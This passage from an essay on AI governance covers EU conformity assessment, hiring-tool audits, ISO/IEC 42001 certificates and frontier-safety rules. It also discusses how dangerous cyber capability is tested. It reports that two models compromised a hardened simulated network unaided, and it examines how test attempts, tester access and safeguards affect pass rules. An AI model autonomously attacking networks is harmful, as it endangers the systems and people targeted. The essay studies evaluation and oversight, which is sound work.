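So no outsider has to examine the recruitment program before its supplier sells it. The supplier can buy a voluntary certificate to reassure customers, but the certificate does not replace its own assessment. The legislators explained in the Act's recitals that they limited the role of professional certifiers at first because certifiers had experience with product safety but not with these other risks. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other uses if it finds that internal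 control protects people too little and there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

For biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces, following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity and also lets the provider avoid independent assessment. This makes the vague clauses in the drafts matter more. A company could follow a standard that lets it choose its own accuracy level, then be the only one to check before sale whether the system reached that level. Authorities could still investigate once the system was on the market.

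Applying EN 18286, the quality management standard, is not enough by itself to let a provider of a high-risk biometric system avoid using a notified body. Article 43 refers to standards for the system's own requirements, such as accuracy and logging, and those are still drafts. If they are not ready when the rules take effect in December 2027, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, every provider of such a system will need a notified body.

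Some providers of biometric systems can't choose their assessor. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body. The amendments published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026 also make the Commission responsible for assessing systems that fall under its AI Office and need an outside assessment.

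A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could be tempted to describe those changes very broadly, and under internal control nobody would object before the system went on sale.

### Notified bodies and an unfinished standard

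A member state needs a designating authority before it can designate a notified body for AI, and several countries were slow to set one up. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports concern that the delays could hold up medical devices that use AI. Some countries chose a single office and others divided the work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications responsible for both notified bodies and market supervision, while Finland spread the tasks across several agencies.

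The July amendments offer a temporary solution for products. A notified body that already assesses medical devices, for instance, may also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if its existing designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can often use one application for both laws. This avoids a queue, but some early assessors of AI will have experience mainly with products such as pacemakers or lifts.

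To prevent mismatches, the amendments introduce codes that specify what each notified body may assess. The codes cover products, biometric systems and underlying AI technologies. The codes do not help biometric providers much in the short term, because no earlier EU product law created a pool of assessors for face recognition.

Notified bodies will also need a common method. VDE describes prEN 18285, a "forthcoming" European standard, as a structured framework for conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC have already produced a technical report on the subject. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, the problems it covers include gaps in existing certification schemes and difficulties with metrics and data quality. The report can help assessors identify these problems, but it contains no requirements that would make them solve a problem in the same way.

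### Do audits find faults?

New York City has the most relevant record, because it made audits of hiring software compulsory. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group. If a program forwards 36 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.5. Two auditors with the same data should get the same number, so this is a highly auditable requirement. But the law sets no minimum, and an employer that publishes 0.5 has complied with it. (Discrimination law is a separate matter.)

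For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the published results. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An investigator who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. Employers may also have withheld bad results, so the ratios in the 18 published reports are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

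*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain the low figure through interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked in the system. Many companies considered their tools exempt under the law's narrow definition. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software suppliers, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. So few interviews can't establish how common each problem was, but they suggest causes that a committee could address by defining the scope and the auditor's right to data.

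New York State's comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those cases may have innocent explanations, but the gap suggests that the outcome depended heavily on who did the review.

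These studies cover whether employers published audits and whether officials noticed when they did not. None measured how often an audit led an employer to fix or abandon a biased tool.

Certification has sometimes failed disastrously in industries that have used it for longer. On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard on working conditions that includes safety, after a local firm inspected it. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but that finding does not explain why an auditor accepted a building that people could not escape.

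The clause was probably not the problem, because barred windows are far easier to see than bias in a ranking program. An inspector either missed them, saw them on a day when the doors were open, or did not report them. ISO/IEC 42006 rules out one part of that case by forbidding certifiers to outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation, though they may still hire individual outside auditors under written agreements on impartiality.

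### Who pays the auditor

The recruitment supplier chooses and pays its certifier, and can go to a competitor next time if the certifier is strict. Providers of most biometric systems can likewise choose any notified body designated for the work. The risk of losing a client can influence even an honest auditor. In the case of the missing risk assessment, the auditor could have defended either grade, but the stricter one would have annoyed the client.

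Under the rules for certifiers, someone other than the auditor must make the certification decision. A certifier may not sell its clients advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It may teach public courses, but only using generic, publicly available information. Staff who have advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing it. The certifier also needs insurance or an equivalent to cover harm its own failures could cause, in proportion to its clients' turnover. These rules remove the conflict between selling advice and judging the result, but the client still pays the certifier.

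*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports a field experiment that changed how pollution auditors were paid in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator there and studied 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

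Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported pollution levels just below the legal limit, although the true levels were often higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their emissions, presumably because auditors had become more likely to report excess pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the repeated measurements. AI audits could easily copy the pool, but repeated measurements need something to measure. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, while a second auditor of a management system can reread the same files and may reasonably grade the same gap differently.

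A laboratory could repeat the paired test on career breaks for the recruitment program and compare its result with the supplier's. An accreditation body could do this for a random sample of certified suppliers and publish how often the results disagreed, but a standard would first have to require suppliers to run the test.

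## Which organisations use the standards, and why

Nobody keeps an official count of the organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. ISO publishes a yearly survey of management system certificates, and Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives the totals for sixteen standards. The totals range from 26 certificates for a quality standard in the oil and gas industry to 1,474,118 for quality management (ISO 9001), with 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the sixteen, probably because it was too new. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models.

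The best available figure is about 350 certified organisations worldwide in mid-2026, which NovelVista, a training company, took from industry compilations. Such lists probably depend on companies announcing their certificates, so they would miss those that don't. The figure is still good enough to show the scale. ISO/IEC 27001 had about 276 certificates at the end of 2024 for every organisation in that estimate.

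The number of certificates can also differ considerably from the number of certified organisations. Oracle has certified separate AI management systems for its cloud AI services, health services, life sciences products, business applications and NetSuite software. If each system has its own certificate, Oracle is one organisation with five certificates.

Adding ISO/IEC 42001 to the ISO Survey would help, but the survey has weaknesses. Its total for ISO 9001 rose by 76% between 2023 and 2024. Because that standard dates from the 1980s, a change in which certifiers reported is a more likely explanation than many new adopters. Mesopartner found that in the 2018 and 2019 editions, the figures by sector often did not add up to a country's total because about 10% of certificates could not be assigned to a sector.

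There is no official breakdown of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by country or sector, but individual certificates give some idea of who seeks certification. Schellman, a US certifier, reports clients ranging from developers of the most capable models to ordinary software companies. BSI certified Saudi Arabia's standards body, which uses AI to validate data in its laboratories. Some certificates cover only the use of AI. LRQA (2025) certified ANS, a British technology company, in its role as an AI user, and the certificate published by Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. A customer who saw only the certification logo might assume that the auditors had assessed AI features in the products Auditdata sells.

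### What the large companies' certificates cover

The same problem arises with companies that develop AI or rent it out. CEPA, a think tank, calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders, but their certificates cover rather different things.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered four services. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and other Microsoft products are certified separately. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, a Polish news report, counts eight certified products in all. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists two groups of business services and the Gemini app. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source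 AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* describes a certificate for one family of models.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give the fullest public description of Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They looked up both in July 2026 in IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates.

| Company | Products and services covered | Model development and research |
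|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe (2024 announcement) | Not named |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Studio, two versions of Dragon Copilot, Copilot Health, Foundry and Security Copilot | Not named |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named |
| IBM | Granite language models | The management system for Granite; no other IBM models named |
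| Anthropic | Claude language models and their deployments | Research and development "supporting the above services" |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's models and products | Development of the models; research not named separately |

A product list doesn't show whether the auditors examined how the company trains its models. They may have, because the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 cover a system's whole life cycle, but a buyer can't assume it. Bedrock, for instance, offers models from several developers, so a certificate for the service is evidence of how AWS manages it, but much weaker evidence of how another developer trained a model offered through it.

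Anthropic's scope includes research, but two competent auditors might interpret its wording differently. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the leading developers use new models internally before releasing them. If a team at Anthropic runs experiments on a model that no customer can yet buy, one auditor could say the work supports Claude, since the model will eventually become part of it. Another could exclude the work until there is a service for it to support.

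The company's public pages don't settle the question. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate without giving its scope, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows only that the certificate exists. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products and refers consumer Claude users to a different page, although the scope that Bodkin and colleagues recorded doesn't distinguish between commercial and consumer products.

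OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to find. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in late July, has columns for two ISO standards on security and privacy but none for ISO/IEC 42001, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* also lists only security and privacy standards. The most likely reason is that these pages are about security and privacy. The omission is still odd, because the certificate's main use is to reassure customers, and these are the pages where customers look.

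Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen. Bodkin and colleagues could give only the statements' version numbers and dates. Outsiders therefore know roughly what each company's management system covers, but not whether either company excluded, for example, the control on reporting adverse effects.

Several of the companies report clean audits. AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. IBM completed the process in under three months without a nonconformity, according to Gauthier and Leist. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot's 2026 recertification recorded no nonconformities and no observations for improvement, for the second audit in a row. These results are believable, because large cloud companies have been through years of security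 audits and know how to prepare. But lenient auditing would also produce clean results, and companies have little reason to announce audits that found problems.

Schellman certified AWS, IBM, Oracle, Anthropic and OpenAI. Having the same certifier may make the verdicts consistent, but if Schellman's auditors tend to treat a missed risk assessment as a minor failure, all five companies benefit, and comparing their results would not reveal the leniency.

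### Why IEEE 7001 and 7010 have so few visible users

There is much less public evidence that anyone uses the IEEE's standards on transparency (IEEE 7001) and wellbeing (IEEE 7010). Researchers have used IEEE 7001 as a condition in a human–robot experiment and as material for a study of designers, while most published examples of IEEE 7010 in use involve invented companies. There are few, if any, documented cases of a manufacturer advertising its IEEE 7001 levels or of a public tender demanding them. Companies may be using both standards privately, since no register would record a design team borrowing a checklist.

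Lack of legal effect can't fully explain why some standards are little used. Hundreds of organisations have paid for an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which also brings no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. The price of the text doesn't explain much in the case of IEEE 7010 either, because it is free.

The lack of a certificate probably matters more. A sales team can put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in a bid, and the customer can mark that requirement as met. An honest IEEE 7001 assessment produces a table of scores, which for RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear, includes a 1 out of 5 for bystanders. The table is more informative than a certificate but much less useful as advertising. IEEE 7010 has no pass mark, so a company can announce only that it did the work. The IEEE does certify products under CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, but a company that wants that mark works from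 the scheme's own criteria.

Applying the IEEE standards also takes staff time that a company could spend on other standards. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 can extend its procedures to ISO/IEC 42001, whereas IEEE 7010 calls for new interviews and surveys. The company can also use ISO/IEC 12792 instead of IEEE 7001 as a list of what to disclose.

Buyers could get more companies to use IEEE 7001 without much effort. If a hospital group required level 3 transparency for incident investigators in its next order of cleaning robots, every bidder would have to read the standard. No buyer seems to have done this, which suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of demand, and demand is harder to create without a certificate.

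### Customers and insurers

Customer demand seems to be the strongest reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Large customers send their suppliers long questionnaires about security and, increasingly, AI. A supplier with a certificate can answer some of the questions at once. CEPA says a certificate gives "nervous corporate customers" evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI, and Oracle offers its certificates to customers for their due diligence.

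Certification can also spread along a supply chain. Microsoft tells customers that they can use Copilot's certificate in their compliance assessment, although they still need an assessor to examine their own controls. A company that builds on certified services has less to document, and its customers may then ask it for a certificate too.

The postponement of the EU's rules on high-risk systems may also have encouraged companies to use the standards. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that rigid laws tend to lag behind the technology and that standards had given it a structure for managing risk. CEPA expects many companies to follow both ISO/IEC 42001, for its commercial value, and the European quality standard, for its legal effect. Large firms can handle the duplicated work, but a firm of twelve people may have to choose one standard.

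Some adopters also sell advice. When KPMG (2026) announced that its Canadian firm had been certified, it mentioned pressure from boards and regulators and added that the experience would help it advise clients facing the same questions. Most published explanations of why companies adopt the standard come from certifiers, consultants and companies that already have the certificate. These explanations are plausible, but companies that considered certification and decided against it would be at least as informative, and they don't announce that decision.

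Insurance could become another incentive. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025 and combines it with audits and insurance against an agent's failures. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification includes regular technical tests of the agent, which an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

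An insurer loses money when an auditor misses a serious fault, which gives it a reason to want strict audits, one that an ordinary certifier lacks. But it cares only about the losses it has insured, so it would have little reason to make the recruitment supplier change how its program treats career breaks, where lawsuits were expected to cost only €10,000 a year. Insurers also set prices from records of past claims, and those records are short for AI agents.

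### State laws that reward a framework

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but some states have offered legal advantages to companies that follow a recognised framework. The best-known framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary and, as CEPA notes, has no official certificate like the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

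The most prominent attempt was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required organisations using AI for decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care. They could show this by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. LawFuel names ISO/IEC 42001 as the alternative. The certificate would have given the recruitment supplier's customers useful evidence in court.

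Colorado's governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect, so the reward never became available. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, legislators removed the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, which let a defendant escape liability even if the accusation is true. Losing the defences matters less than it might seem, because legislators also removed the duty that a defendant would have been accused of breaching.

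The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. A rejected job applicant may gain more from a right to information than from the employer's management system, but the employer now has much less incentive to adopt the standard.

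Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. The condition is well chosen because it rewards companies for looking for their own violations. A 2025 Montana law requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that considers NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar standard. The policy only has to consider the standard, so a company could comply by reading it and rejecting most of it.

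It is hard to audit whether a company "substantially complies" with NIST's framework, because the framework consists of outcomes and suggestions. Two judges could disagree about whether the same company has done enough. A company might pay for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate simply to have a document to show a judge.

These laws probably explain little of the uptake so far. Colorado's reward never applied, Texas's is recent, and AWS had its certificate more than a year before the Texas law took effect. Some companies may have acted early because they expected Colorado's rules to survive.

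### Do certified companies behave differently?

Evidence on AI companies is thin. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) comes closest to showing a change in practice. It describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company, compared the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with those of the standards it already followed and extended its existing security and data procedures. Its AI team also started a library of research on AI risks for all staff and defined metrics for monitoring the company's AI assistant. The changes are useful and specific, but the company is describing its own work and might have done much of it without the standard.

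*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. These gains mainly benefit the organisations themselves. For example, a recruitment supplier could gain its customers' trust without changing how it treats career breaks.

A convincing study would compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. Researchers have done this for older management standards, and their results are the best available analogy.

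Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about satisfying customers, which would explain why the commercial gains were clearer than the safety gains. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives, so its commercial benefits could also be clearer than its safety benefits.

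Research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is more encouraging for people outside the company. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those certified to ISO 14001 spent less time violating the Act. They adjusted statistically for well-run facilities being more likely to seek certification, though such adjustments can't rule out every hidden difference between the two groups.

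An important weakness of the analogy is that inspectors were already checking those facilities against legal limits, so a manager who set up an environmental management system had a definite target and a regulator who might notice if the facility missed it. A recruitment supplier has no agreed error rate to aim for, and the people it wrongly rejects seldom find out. The ISO 14001 result may therefore depend on regulation that most AI companies do not yet face.

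Researchers could already test directly whether certification makes recruitment software fairer. They would run the paired career-break test on products from certified and uncertified suppliers, then repeat it after some of the uncertified suppliers had obtained a certificate. If the gap in rankings between candidates with and without career breaks shrank no faster among the newly certified suppliers than among the rest, employers would have good reason to stop treating the certificate as evidence of fairness.

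## Whether standards could carry frontier-safety requirements

Frontier-safety requirements are meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid or help with making a pathogen. A biased recruitment program harms applicants one at a time, and a laboratory can count the cases, but a committee can't use a record of past accidents to set a limit for severe harm, because even the first accident could be a disaster. No harmonised standard covers frontier models yet, but several other texts already fill part of that role.

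### Rules that exist without a standard

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, on which other firms build their products. If a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is one way to meet these duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, which took nine months.

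The Code's safety chapter has ten commitments. A company that signs it must write a framework for assessing systemic risks and deciding which are acceptable, and apply it to its models. The company must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before release and, as the law firm BCLP notes, report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

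The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) will often require signatories to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The chapter uses "state of the art" to mean work at the forefront of research that goes beyond ordinary best practice, while the Commission's request for high-risk standards uses it to mean accepted good practice. A committee that turned the chapter into a standard under a similar request could therefore weaken the requirement even if it kept the same wording.

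Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The Code does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards provide. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This gives standards only a weak role in the law, because a developer could accurately write that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and found little in it about catastrophic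 risk. If a committee published a demanding frontier standard, the developer would find it harder to explain why it wasn't using that standard.

At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of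 accelerating ambition*.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Providers that sign | Large frontier developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Main duty | A risk framework, and a report on each model | A published framework, which the developer must follow | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and board oversight |
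| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The provider, but the Commission can challenge it | The developer | The company |
| Legal consequence | Fines for breaching the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

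The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), describes these as "minimum internal standards". The word "standards" is also misleading here, because each company could write its own. A recognised body would have to agree on a common text before anyone could compare the six companies.

The accord does not define who may do the audit or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which certified both Anthropic and OpenAI to ISO/IEC 42001 and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being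 undercut by careless ones. Both auditors could profit from filling this gap, but they are right that it exists. ISO's rules for certifiers already cover conflicts of interest, so the companies could adopt those rules without waiting for a frontier standard.

### What the standards bodies have under way

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request standards on the duties of general-purpose model providers. There is no public sign that it has. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of the main projects of JTC 21, the European committee, includes none on general-purpose models.

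According to Hallensleben (2025), who has chaired JTC 21, the committee's standards cover all types of AI late in the supply chain, when someone uses a system for a high-risk purpose, while the Code covers generative AI near the start. If a recruitment supplier builds its product on a rented language model, JTC 21's standards will apply to the product and the Code to the model.

SC 42, the international subcommittee, comes closer to frontier safety with ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a project on assessing systems that generate text. According to ISO, the document covers safety and includes requirements as well as guidance. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts met in Singapore in April 2026 to consider this and other work. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the document is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI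 TS 42119-7* describes a companion project that gives guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

Red teaming and benchmarking produce different kinds of evidence. According to BSI's description of the generative AI project, benchmarking scores a system against a target or criteria defined in advance, while red teaming has no such target or criteria. A red team can find a dangerous fault that no benchmark covers, but if it finds nothing, an auditor still doesn't know whether the model passed. A clause based on red teaming therefore needs a separate rule for what counts as a pass.

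In the United States, a standards committee called INCITS is working on risk management for frontier AI. In June it was still looking for contributors, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). The project has the support of the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum has published technical reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and, in February 2026, managing advanced cyber risks. These reports could save a committee a great deal of work. But they come from the companies that the standard would regulate, so a committee would need outside experts to judge what they leave out.

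### A clause about people: Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires a company to define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. The last column shows the arrangement that is sufficient under the Code, which allows smaller companies some flexibility.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or another independent body |
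| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | An executive who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

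Much of this is auditable. Two auditors reading the same job descriptions and board minutes would agree on whether the executive who monitors risk also runs product development. They would agree less often on what "as appropriate" and "suitable" mean. Suppose a company's head of safety doesn't run research but receives a bonus that depends on releasing models on time. One auditor might accept the arrangement because the duties are separate, while another might reject it because the bonus gives the head of safety a reason to avoid delaying a release.

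In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of the Code's provisions on risk responsibility. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification, and adds a detailed checklist. Companies evidently had trouble with this clause even though assigning responsibilities within an organisation requires no new science. However, the checklist is based on practice in other dangerous industries and is already close to a draft standard.

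A committee might write: "The provider shall assign the monitoring of systemic risk to a named executive who has no responsibility for research, products or sales and no pay linked to release dates. This executive shall report to the board at least every three months." An auditor could check this from contracts, an organisation chart and board minutes. The clause would need a rule for small firms, where one person may have several roles.

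Requiring a management system might also conflict with the Commission's checklist, which discourages clauses about a company rather than its product. EN 18286 could rely on Article 17, which requires a quality management system, but the Act's duties for models with systemic risk don't mention one. The committee would therefore have to argue that a provider can't assess and reduce these risks without clear responsibilities. That argument seems reasonable, but lawyers could dispute it.

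A company could meet the clause and still ignore its risk executive. To check for this, the auditor could ask for a list of the executive's objections to releases in the past year and what the company did after each one. If there were no objections, the auditor would learn little, because the models might have been safe or the executive might have been too timid to object.

### A clause about capability: the cyber threshold

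Frontier developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it could either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

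The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has produced evidence on this threshold. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that both OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network, a cyber range built for practising attacks, was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for the two models.

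That conclusion is convincing, but the threshold is not auditable as worded because it doesn't specify the test conditions. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A strict auditor could argue that a network without active defenders is not a "well-defended" target. Another could reply, from the same evidence, that a model that succeeds every time without help would probably still succeed fairly often against defenders.

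To settle the matter, a clause has to fix at least the items below. The wording is invented and deliberately general.

| What the clause fixes | Loose wording | Wording that two teams could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The property | "Poses serious cyber risks" | Gains full control of a network of a specified type, with specified defences, without human help |
| The testers' effort | "Reasonable efforts" | A minimum budget for each attempt, a minimum number of expert hours and a list of permitted tools |
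| The testers' access | "Appropriate access" | The version with safeguards off, its intermediate reasoning, and permission to train it further for the task |
| The pass rule | "No significant capability" | A minimum number of independent attempts, and the number of successes that counts as reaching the threshold |

Testers' effort and access matter because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may refuse a request it would have accepted with slightly different wording, or run out of budget an hour before it would have succeeded. A test of the public version, with its safeguards on, measures the safeguards and the capability together. Customers may care most about that combination, but a developer deciding how well to protect the model from theft needs to know the capability alone, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

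If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 60 attempts, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. A tester who applies the pass rule and sees 60 failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is below about 5%.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Rough cost at $168 an attempt |
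|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | $10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 |

The price is the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the institute's test. Failed attempts may cost more or less. A serious test would cost more overall because it also needs staff and a realistic network. Even so, the number of attempts may not be the main obstacle for companies of this size.

Attackers can try again after a failure. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. A committee could reasonably decide that a single clear success means the model has reached the threshold. It would then also need to set a minimum number of attempts, because otherwise a developer that wanted a clean result would run as few as it could. A model with a 5% success rate would get through a test of ten attempts without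 a success about 60% of the time.

The attempts also have to be independent of one another. If a model attacks one network 60 times and the same defense stops it every time, the tester learns about that defense but little about how the model would do against other networks. Sixty attempts on 60 different networks would be better evidence of general capability, though expensive to set up. More attempts don't correct for weak testers. The 4.9% applies only to the prompts, tools and budget used in the test, and a more skilled team might succeed half the time.

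### What a standard would add

Shared definitions would be useful even without an agreed limit. Developers use their own threshold names and tests, so one company's "High" may correspond to another's second level or to nothing at all. If they all had to report the budget per attempt, the number of attempts and the testers' access in the same format, a regulator could at least see whose test was harder. A committee could agree on that format without deciding how much cyber risk society should accept.

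In Europe, the largest benefit of a frontier standard would be its legal effect. Once cited, it would give providers the presumption of conformity that the Code can't, which is a strong incentive to follow the standard. It would also give some content to SB 53's reference to standards and to the accord's audits. The worst outcome would probably be a vague standard that still carried the presumption, because the Code at least leaves the burden of proof with the provider.

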